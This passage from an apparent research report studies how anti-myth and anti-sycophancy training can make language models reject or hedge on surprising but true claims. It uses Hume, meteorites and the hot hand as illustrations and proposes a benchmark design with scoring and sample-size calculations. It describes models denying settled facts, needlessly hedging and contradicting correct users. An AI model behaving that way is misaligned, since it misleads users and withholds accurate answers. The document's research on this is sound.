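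It is also unclear whether people and models become doubtful for the same reason. Someone who reads about fake news may conclude that it is common, or may feel less sure of everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that a change in bias can mean either that people demand more support before believing a headline or that all headlines seem less true to them. Steering a model could produce the second effect by lowering its support for every claim equally, but the scores would look the same in either case.

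The true items in these studies were mostly ordinary news and political claims. The split between welcome and unwelcome headlines comes closest to isolating surprising truths, but unwelcome headlines are not always surprising, and the Tuskegee study can surprise people whatever their politics.

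## When human sceptics were wrong, and when surprise is a fair reason for doubt

A person who asks for more evidence before accepting a surprising claim may be reasoning well, even if the claim turns out to be true. Philosophers and scientists have argued for centuries about how much more to ask for.

### The prince who had never seen ice

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles*, describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost he heard. The prince was wrong, but Hume thinks he "reasoned justly". We trust witnesses because, in our experience, their reports usually match the facts. But experience also gives us reason to doubt a report of something we have never seen. The prince had only seen liquid water, and water freezes suddenly rather than by degrees, so nothing he knew would have led him to expect ice, and he needed very strong testimony to believe in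 it.

Hume says in a note that people in the prince's position, who have never seen water during a Russian winter, "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. They may ask for more witnesses, but they can't rule out ice. By the same standard, ChatGPT could reasonably doubt that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, but not deny it.

According to *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors*, early critics objected that Hume's theory would stop anyone from inferring a new fact. *Weighing Miracles* (2024) raises a similar worry about the prince. Hume partly answers this in his essay. He imagines that authors in every language recorded eight days of darkness over the whole earth in January 1600, and that travellers found the same tradition everywhere. He writes that philosophers should then accept the event as certain and look for its causes.

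Hume makes an exception for miracles that support a new religion. People have invented so many of these that he thinks sensible people should reject any new one "without farther examination". The ideal judge who has met only false claims of some kind likewise never accepts another. Hume is less strict about gossip. He says rumours of marriages spread quickly because people enjoy telling them, and that no sensible person pays attention to one until better evidence confirms it. He is advising people to wait, whereas the models in Lai's test that doubted real celebrity news called it fake.

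### What "extraordinary claims" means in numbers

In 1979, the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the best-known version of this idea, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces it to Hume and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Sceptics value it highly, and one blog post, *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007), calls it "an indispensable shield against outlandish claims".

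By Bayes' rule, a claim that starts with low odds needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Suppose you give a claim one chance in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999. You then read a report that would be 20 times more likely to appear if the claim were true. The odds rise to 20 to 999, so the claim still has only a 2% chance of being true. A second report of the same quality raises this to 29%, and a third to 89%.

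None of these reports is extraordinary by itself. Deming similarly argues that extraordinary evidence is a very large number of observations, not a special kind of evidence. But the calculation works only if the reports are independent, so three newspapers that copied the same story would count as one report.

A single ordinary report can also establish a very improbable claim. In a lottery with a million tickets, the chance that ticket 123,456 won is one in a million. If a newspaper that prints the right number 99% of the time then prints 123,456, that chance rises to 99%. A misprint could have produced any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it would almost never have produced 123,456.

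How strongly a report supports a claim therefore depends on how often people would produce such a report if the claim were false. People often invent stories about government plots, so an anonymous post about one is weak evidence. They rarely invent decades of medical records and an official apology, so the evidence for the Tuskegee study is more than strong enough to justify believing it, even though it resembles a conspiracy theory.

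The principle doesn't justify rejecting a claim without looking at the evidence, because someone who hasn't looked doesn't know the likelihood ratio. They can reasonably expect a claim that starts with low odds to be false, and perhaps choose not to check it, but they can't reasonably tell others that the evidence has refuted it. As Deming points out, Sagan himself wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued".

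People also disagree about which claims are extraordinary. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who published a similar principle before Sagan, counted anything unexpected as extraordinary. Deming objects that what people expect depends on their own experience, and would reserve the word for claims that a huge body of evidence contradicts. A book chapter that shares Deming's title, *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, applies the principle to claims known to be highly improbable, but calls it irrational to demand extraordinary evidence for claims that are "merely amazing or bizarre". McMahon, in *Carl Sagan was wrong*, argues that common sense is a poor guide because modern science is full of bizarre and counter-intuitive findings.

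Deming's definition seems too narrow, because a low base rate is also a fair reason to doubt a claim at first. But good evidence about the particular claim should soon outweigh the base rate, and a model that rejects whatever sounds like folklore ignores that evidence.

### Stones from the sky

Writers who criticise sceptics often tell a story about meteorites. In the popular version, eighteenth-century scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as peasant superstition and refused to look at the evidence.

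Many scholars did dismiss such reports, but some investigated them. After witnesses reported that a stone had fallen at Lucé in France in 1768, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues analysed it for the French Academy of Sciences. They misread the evidence and concluded that the stone was an ordinary one struck by lightning.

In 1803, thousands of stones fell near the French town of L'Aigle. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there, questioned people in many places, and collected samples. His report persuaded most of the remaining doubters in France. It drew on many witnesses who were unlikely to have all copied one story, as the calculation above requires. A model could do the equivalent by searching for independent sources before calling a strange report false.

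### Surprising results in psychology

The best numerical support for doubting surprising claims comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies from 2008. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports that 97 of the original studies had found a positive result, but only 35 of the 97 repeats found a statistically significant result in the same direction.

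People outside the teams repeating the studies rated how surprising each effect was on a scale from 1 to 6. More surprising effects were less likely to replicate, but the correlation was weak (−0.244). If the relationship were linear, about 46% of the less surprising half of the studies would have replicated, compared with about 26% of the more surprising half.

The exact figure is uncertain, since with 97 studies the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.42 to −0.05. The correlation was almost the same (−0.241) when the teams judged for themselves whether they had replicated the effect, but only −0.113 when replication meant that the original effect size fell within the repeat study's margin of error. Each study had only four or five raters on average, so noise in their ratings may have hidden a stronger relationship.

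The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better than surprise did. Replication had a correlation of −0.327 with the original p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Among studies with a p-value below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04.

These figures come from three psychology journals, and the teams mostly repeated studies that were cheap and practical to run. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original finding was false. More importantly, most of the claims rested on one article. Surprise is a useful warning when the evidence is that thin, but it is little reason to doubt a claim supported by far more evidence, such as the account of the Tuskegee study.

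### The hot hand

Sceptics can also be wrong about a popular belief. Basketball players and fans have long believed in the "hot hand", meaning that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded that this was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". In their main experiment, 26 college players each took about 100 shots from a distance at which they made roughly half. On average, players made 49% of their shots after three or more makes in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that was not statistically significant.

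Experts accepted this conclusion for about 30 years. Scientific American quotes the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman calling the hot hand "a massive and widespread cognitive illusion". Then Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the method.

The mistake appears even with three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, we can work out what share of the flips straight after a head are also heads.

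| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and in six of them at least one flip follows a head. The average share over those six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ½ + 1) / 6 = 5/12

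which is about 42%, not 50%. The coin has no memory. Of the eight flips in the table that follow a head, exactly four are heads. The average comes out lower because every sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes. HHH contains two heads that follow a head, but it has no more weight than HTT, which contains one tail that follows a head.

Gilovich and colleagues calculated a percentage for each player and then averaged over the players, which creates the same bias, and the bias is larger for longer streaks. For a player who takes 100 shots and always has a 50% chance of scoring, the expected share of makes after three makes in a row is 8 percentage points lower than after three misses in a row. The researchers compared their result with zero when they should have compared it with −8 percentage points.

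Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the difference for each player, using that player's shooting percentage and number of shots. The average difference rose from 3 to 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. The corrected average is slightly larger than the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the NBA in the 2015–16 season. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players with enough data shot better after makes than after misses.

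Correcting for the bias changed the results of other experiments in the same way. In a repeat of the study with Olympic players who took only 40 shots each, the difference went from −2 points to +18, because the bias is much larger in short sequences. Three other sets of shooting data gave corrected differences of 4, 7 and 8 points.

In *couple thoughts regarding hot hand fallacy argument*, the statistician Gelman (2018) writes of the experts who had believed the hot hand was a fallacy, "It turns out we were all wrong." He quotes the writer Jason Collins, who suggests the mistake lasted because researchers' wish to demonstrate one bias led them to overlook another. They thought that slight cues, such as images of money, could change behaviour, but never asked why a player's own recent shots would have no effect.

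### What remains disputed

The corrected data are less decisive than the 13-point average suggests. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, used tests that avoid the bias and found that much of the evidence in the 1985 data came from one player, "Shooter 109", who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. Four of their eight tests on the whole group were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained so when they excluded him. However, that test compared shots after three makes with shots after three misses, the comparison Miller and Sanjurjo emphasise.

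Ritzwoller and Romano also calculated what the experiments could have detected. If half of all players made 53.8% of their shots after three makes and 46.2% after three misses, while the other half never varied, none of the four shooting experiments they examined would have had a good chance of detecting it. The data therefore can't show whether hot hands are generally weak or strong.

Real games are harder to study because defenders react to a player who is scoring, and the player may attempt harder shots. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, used a model to estimate the difficulty of each shot over two NBA seasons. Depending on the length of the streak, between 24 and 41 of the 153 players shot significantly better than expected after making their previous shots, compared with about eight expected by chance. But on average, the 153 players shot 1 to 3 percentage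 points worse than expected.

The cause of a streak is also uncertain. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, found streaks in five seasons of free throws, which are shots taken without a defender. They suspect that the streaks occur because players have better and worse periods, not because one success causes the next. Pelechrinis and Winston suggest that some players may find a weak defender and keep shooting against him.

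Even if hot hands exist, people may believe in them too strongly. Guy Molyneux, in a letter that Gelman (2017) published, argues that the effect is at most small in competitive sports, and that people's belief in it can reasonably be considered a kind of error. Fans surveyed for the 1985 study expected a player who usually makes half of his shots to make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss. That 19-point gap looks too large, but the fans were judging an imaginary player from only his previous shot. Ritzwoller and Romano found no measurement of people's beliefs that they could compare directly with real shooting.

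### The hot hand as a training example

Suppose a developer had compiled a list of myths in 2010 and included the hot hand, with the answer "No, shooting streaks are just chance." A careful reviewer would probably have approved that answer, because leading psychologists and best-selling books supported it. A model trained on the same list today would learn to deny something the evidence now partly supports.

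The hot hand is a popular belief that experts rejected too confidently. It is not a surprising truth in this report's sense, because most fans already believed in it and the evidence is still mixed. Lists of myths consist of popular beliefs that experts reject, so mistakes of this kind will end up on them. Training a model on such a mistake could also strengthen its tendency to treat popular beliefs as false.

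Changing the answer to "yes" would also be overconfident. A better answer would be that some players do shoot in streaks, but that the typical size of the effect is uncertain and nobody has yet shown how far fans overestimate it.

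## How to test a model for reversed errors

A test for reversed errors needs true claims that people tend to doubt, and it needs versions of the same model with and without anti-myth training. The closest precedents come from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Developers train models against sycophancy much as they train them against myths, and a model can overcorrect and start contradicting users who are right.

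Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered a small Llama model away from agreeing with users, then presented it with both sides of each topic. On six well-established facts, agreement with the correct side (for example, that the Earth is round) fell by 20%. Agreement with the wrong side started below 6% and stayed there, so a test using only the false statements would have missed the harm. On six common misconceptions, agreement fell by 24% on one side and 20% on the other. Agreement on matters of taste mostly fell much further, so the steering did not just make the model disagree with everything equally.

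Other researchers have found similar side effects. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which a model answers a question wrongly and the user then tentatively suggests the right answer. It concludes that simply training models to be sceptical of users can make them reject true information. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that models trained or steered to resist baseless pressure often became less willing to change their answers when a user offered real evidence.

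### Four groups of claims

A model that simply reversed popular opinion would get a perfect score on a test of only popular myths and surprising truths, because most people are wrong about both. A tester can prevent this by including both true and false claims among those most people believe and among those most people doubt.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** (most people guess "false") | The Sun looks white from space. | The Sun looks green from space. |
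| **Ordinary** (most people guess "true") | Earth's oceans are visible from the Moon. | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. |

Popular myths belong in the bottom right, and reversed errors on surprising truths appear in the top left. The claims in each row sound about equally believable, so a model can't use plausibility to tell which are true.

The groups should also match in subject, length and familiarity. Familiarity matters because models tend to reject assumptions they can't confirm, as Wang and colleagues found. If the surprising truths were more obscure than the ordinary ones, a tester could mistake a model's lack of knowledge for a tendency to doubt surprising claims. When a model's training text is public, a tester can count how many documents mention each fact. For other models, the number of views of the relevant Wikipedia page is a rough substitute.

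At least half of the surprising truths should be ones that correct no familiar myth, like the Tuskegee study. The Sun's colour doesn't qualify, since TruthfulQA has a question about it.

### Finding and checking the claims

None of the existing collections fills all four groups. *Fun Facts* (2016) describes a program that picks trivia from Wikipedia, but readers found only about half of its top choices surprising. *Wiki-based Communities of Interest* (2023) offers statements about how a person differs from a group. One is that Bong Joon-ho, unlike 96% of winners of the Oscar for best director, speaks Korean and not English. Few people would be surprised that a Korean director speaks Korean, and giving his acceptance speech through a translator doesn't show that he speaks no English. A quiz that Moore (2016) describes on the website Clearer Thinking is closer to what a tester needs, because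 it mixes surprising facts with surprising falsehoods.

Fact-checking archives contain many false claims but few true ones. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) draws on 60,000 claims, 90% of them labelled false, and found only 30 true ones from 2024. It also counted claims rated "unproven" as false, although an unproven claim may be true. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) provides 61,500 claims in 30 languages, but it deliberately includes some from after models' knowledge cutoffs, and a tester would have to remove those claims.

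Ordinary claims are easier to find. *Layer of Truth* (2025) takes questions from an existing collection, the General Knowledge Norms, and pairs each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages.

People then have to rate how surprising the claims are. In *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018), 106 participants said whether each fact surprised them and whether they already knew it. For this test, raters should see true and false claims mixed together without the answers, guess which are true, and say which answers they already knew. The tester would then exclude guesses from anyone who already knew the answer. With 30 raters left, a claim could count as surprising if at least 20 guess it is false, because 30 people guessing at random would reach 20 only about 5% of the time.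 A true claim isn't surprising if most raters already knew it, whatever the rest guessed.

Two people should check every label against a primary source, such as the text of the law for a claim about marriage. A commenter on the forum post *Gaming TruthfulQA* found that about 60% of TruthfulQA's citations were to Wikipedia. A Wikipedia article can lead a checker to the primary source but shouldn't replace it. Each label also needs a date, since laws and records change. The test should leave out events after the model's knowledge cutoff and claims that experts still dispute, such as the hot hand.

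### Wording each claim both ways

If the model judges both "The Sun looks white from space" and "The Sun does not look white from space", the right answer is "no" for exactly one of them. The model accepts the fact if it says yes to the positive version or no to the negative one. Negation reverses the truth label, and any other rewording can change it by accident, so someone must check the label of each new sentence.

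The way a question is negated can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) asked 29 models what follows from statements such as that someone will probably be at a party. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, depending on whether they used a prefix, as in "incorrect", or the word "not". A tester should therefore use one form of negation throughout, and avoid "Is it not true that", which can sound like an invitation to agree.

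Hasan and colleagues also found that most models favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right or on questions where "no" was right, whichever was lower. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore score zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

Using both wordings also allows a tester to separate doubt about claims from a preference for the word "no". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, did this for a different decision. They asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in some situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, then reworded the question so that "no" meant using it. Let t be the threshold for accepting a claim and b the preference for saying "no". Applied to claims, their reasoning gives

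c with positive wording = t + b

c with negative wording = t − b

so t is the average of the two and b is half the difference. If c is +0.9 with positive wording and −0.3 with negative wording, then t is 0.3 and b is 0.6. Two thirds of the apparent scepticism in the positive version would come from the word "no". Of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested this way, four had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred "no", while the other 12 remained reluctant after the correction.

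As a last check on the wording, a tester can train Namjoo and colleagues' six-feature classifier on the finished claims. If it separates true claims from false ones with an AUC well above 0.5, the wording still contains clues to the answers.

### Before and after training

The test compares three versions of one model: the original, a version with anti-myth training, and a control. Laubrock's training study is a good template because its versions differed only in a small set of added judgments. Here, the anti-myth version would be trained on corrected myths, and the control on the same number of neutral items of similar length. Any difference between these two versions then comes from the corrections rather than from extra training in general. In a test of steering, the control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

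All versions of the model should receive identical prompts. None of the test claims may appear in the training data in any wording, and some should concern subjects that the training never mentions. When Dong and colleagues trained four models on correct answers about tools, accuracy rose by 17 to 24 percentage points on new questions of the same kind, but on other tests the models did not consistently improve at telling when to act.

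A single training run isn't enough, because results can vary widely between runs, as they did for the trained Llama in *Beyond Belief*. Testing more claims doesn't reduce that variation. Three runs of each version, differing only in their random seeds, are a reasonable minimum.

The tester should count a truth as lost only if the model accepted it before the training. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses a similar rule for medical questions, keeping only conversations in which the model answered correctly before the user challenged it. A tester could ask the original model about each truth five times in each wording and keep the truths that it accepts at least four times in both wordings.

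Some of these truths will fail the next test by chance, because models don't always repeat their answers, and the control shows how many. If the control rejects 8% of them and the version with anti-myth training rejects 20%, that training accounts for about 12 percentage points.

This filtered set is unsuitable for calculating d′ and c because it fixes the starting share of accepted truths near 100%. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in a memory experiment. With the hit rate fixed at its ceiling, both measures depended only on false alarms and could no longer separate discrimination from bias. A tester should therefore calculate d′ and c from all the claims and use the filtered set only to count lost truths.

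### Scoring the answers

Each version should judge every claim twice, once by answering only "true" or "false" and once in its own words. The short answers give H, the share of truths accepted, and F, the share of falsehoods accepted, from which d′ and c can be calculated. Accuracy alone can mislead, as *GeoContext* (2026) also notes for a test of location claims.

If a model accepts all 200 truths in a group, z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy, which Laubrock also used, is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which makes H 200.5/201. If the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" are available, the tester can also calculate the AUC.

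The free answers show what a user would actually read. The examples in the table are invented.

| Code | What the answer does | Example about the Tuskegee study |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | States the truth plainly | "Yes. The study ran from 1932 to 1972." |
| Needless hedge | Presents a settled fact as a claim or dispute | "Some people allege that this happened." |
| Refusal | Gives no answer | "I can't comment on that." |
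| Denial | Calls the truth false | "No, there was no such study." |

Graders should record separately whether an answer wrongly mentions a myth or misconception, because this can happen even when the facts are right. *Truth Forest* (2023), which presents a method for steering models toward truth, gives an example. When asked whether old soldiers ever die, a Llama model said yes without steering. With steering, it began "This is a common myth" and then explained that old soldiers can die at any age. The "myth" may have been the saying that old soldiers never die, but a reader could easily take the opening as a no.

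*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) similarly distinguishes answers that soften a claim, with words such as "alleges" or "suggests", from answers that mark it as wrong, with words such as "debunked" or "so-called". A tester could use the paper's word lists to find answers to read closely.

Another model can do most of the grading. *Why LLMs Give In* used one to grade 1.2 million trials and checked its judgments against human ones. But a grader can make reversed errors too, as GPT-judge did with gravity on the space station. Its prompt should include the checked answer and ask only whether the reply accepts, doubts or denies it. The prompt shouldn't identify which version of the model wrote the reply, and people should grade a sample from each of the four groups.

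The results should list each code separately. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) does something similar, reporting wrong and uncertain answers separately when it measures side effects on users who are right.

### Reading the results

The invented figures below show what anti-myth training might do to judgements of surprising claims.

| Outcome | Truths accepted | Falsehoods accepted | d′ | c | Total accuracy |
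|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |
| Better discrimination | 88% | 20% | 2.02 | −0.17 | 84% |
| Higher criterion only | 63% | 15% | 1.37 | +0.35 | 74% |
| Both | 75% | 8% | 2.08 | +0.37 | 83.5% |
| Worse discrimination | 68% | 42% | 0.67 | −0.13 | 63% |

A test that uses only falsehoods would rank the model with only a higher criterion above the one with better discrimination, because the first rejects 85% of the falsehoods and the second rejects 80%. But the first model also no longer accepts 17 of every 100 truths, which this test would miss.

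When both measures rise, the model rejects slightly more truths than the control but makes far fewer mistakes overall. Lowering its criterion to the control's −0.16 would raise the share of truths it accepts from 75% to about 88%, and the share of falsehoods from 8% to about 19%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether rejecting truths or accepting falsehoods does more harm.

A fall in d′ suggests that the model has lost knowledge, but doesn't prove it, because a model's answers can get worse while the information stays in its activations, as Laubrock's study showed. A tester with access to the activations should run a probe before concluding that training erased anything.

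Comparing the two rows of the design shows which kinds of claim the model has become more likely to reject. If c rises for both surprising and ordinary claims, the model has become more likely to reject claims in general. If it rises only for surprising claims, the model has learned to reject what sounds unlikely. If it rises only for ordinary claims, the model has learned to reject what most people believe, which would cause reversed errors on familiar truths but not on surprising ones.

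### How many claims the test needs

Suppose the control accepts 90% of surprising truths and a tester wants to detect a fall to 80%. The usual standards are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, counting differences in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If each version judged a different sample of truths, each sample would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

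or about 200 truths. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two standards.

In the proposed test, though, all versions judge the same truths, so a different calculation applies. Only the truths on which two versions disagree carry any information about the difference between them. Let l be the share that the control accepts and the other version rejects, and g the share for which the reverse is true. Then

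n = [1.96√(l + g) + 0.84√(l + g − (l − g)²)]² / (l − g)²

| Lost (l) | Gained (g) | Truths needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | about 76 |
| 12% | 2% | about 108 |
| 15% | 5% | about 155 |
| 18% | 8% | about 202 |

The net fall is 10 percentage points in every row. The bottom row describes two versions whose answers to the same truth are unrelated. Versions of one model should agree more often than that, so 200 truths should be enough. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) also shows that the ability to detect a difference depends on how often two models agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that also covers asking each question several times.

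If the original model accepts 80% of the surprising truths, a tester must start with 250 to have 200 left after filtering out the rest. Showing that acceptance fell more for surprising truths than for ordinary ones could take about twice as many statements in each group, because the comparison combines the uncertainty in both falls.

To report the result with a margin of error, a tester can use the method in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026). If L truths were lost and G gained, the standard error of the net change is

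√[L + G − (L − G)²/n] / n

With 26 of 200 truths lost and 6 gained, the fall is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6 to 15.4. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would widen the interval to 3.1–16.9.

This approximation fails when very few answers change. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses an exact version of McNemar's test when fewer than ten answers change. The test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if losses and gains were equally likely. Seven losses and one gain would give a p-value of 0.07, so even that result could be due to chance.

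Asking about the same fact in several wordings doesn't add more facts to the test. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested one model on 25 facts in five framings each. The model made 18 errors when the question took a falsehood for granted and one to four in each of the other framings. The paper warns that treating the 125 prompts as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. A tester who uses several wordings should therefore average the results for each fact first, or resample whole facts when calculating the margin of error.

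### Varying the share of truths

If the test finds reversed errors, the next step is to vary the number of surprising truths in the training data. Each run below has 200 corrected myths, since fewer than 200 training questions produced most of the improvement Joshi and colleagues found. Unrelated tasks, such as rewriting a sentence, keep the total at 400 items. Ordinary facts would be poor filler because they would add true claims to every run.

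| Surprising truths as a share of claims | Myths | Surprising truths | Unrelated tasks | Truths an ideal judge would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| 10% | 200 | 22 | 178 | 25% |
| 25% | 200 | 67 | 133 | 52% |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 0 | 78% |

The last column shows what the base-rate formula predicts for a judge with a d′ of 1.53. A real model will probably not match these numbers, since Laubrock's models moved their thresholds by very different amounts. But if the base rate is the cause, acceptance of new surprising truths should rise with each step while d′ stays about the same. A rise in d′ would instead suggest that the model learned something from the added truths about how to judge such claims.

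Two further runs would help distinguish between the explanations. One would replace the 200 surprising truths with 200 ordinary ones. These should reduce reversed errors about as much as the surprising truths did if the model has learned a base rate for claims in general, but only a little if it has learned to reject whatever sounds like folklore. The other run would keep only myths but reword half the corrections to begin with "yes", as in "Yes, you may drive barefoot in Texas". If this reduced reversed errors, it would suggest that the model had learned to prefer "no".

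Every run should also measure how many myths the model accepts. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) describes training an audio model to resist misleading feedback on 5,000 examples, a quarter of which covered an opposite behaviour. But it defined success mainly as reducing the targeted error, so a tester using that measure couldn't tell whether the opposite-behaviour examples had prevented any harm.

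### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to train on matched truths along with the myths. This worked when Murray and colleagues balanced Tülu 3's rebuttals with correct statements about inventors. The main obstacle is finding enough surprising truths, since the 50% run needs 200 for training and about 250 more for testing.

Balancing the wording takes less work. A developer can remove the pairs that give the answer away, as Namjoo and colleagues did, or rewrite corrections so that "yes" and "no" are right equally often. This should reduce errors caused by a preference for "no", but it would not change the base rate.

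Replay, which mixes ordinary questions into the training, can bring back some of the original mistakes. When Hu and colleagues trained MACAW on only 256 pairs of questions, adding replay reduced the share of false premises it detected from 81.3% to 72.1%. The drop was much smaller with all 1,187 training pairs, so a larger paired set may limit it. These are averages of three runs that varied by several points. Replay also restored much of the quality of MACAW's ordinary answers. Training on all the pairs had lowered their score for overlap with the reference answers from 55 to 32, and replay raised it to 49. But replay is unlikely to keep a model from doubting surprising truths, since it did little to improve results on the paired true premises.

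If the only change is a higher criterion, a developer may be able to lower it without retraining. Dong and colleagues added a constant to the model's score for one answer, using 50 labelled examples to choose its size. In 19 of 20 comparisons, this worked as well as steering the model's activations. But in the invented example where only the criterion rose, moving it back to the control's level would make the model accept every truth it had come to doubt and every falsehood it had learned to reject, so the training would have achieved nothing. The constant also applies only to short answers with a fixed form, so it wouldn't stop a model from calling a truth a myth in free text.

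A developer can compare these remedies by how much each one changes both error rates. Suppose a remedy makes the model accept 10 percentage points more of the surprising truths but also 3 points more of the myths. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the remedy is worthwhile unless users ask about myths more than 3.3 times as often as about surprising truths. In medicine, where believing a myth may do more harm than doubting an odd fact, that threshold would be lower.
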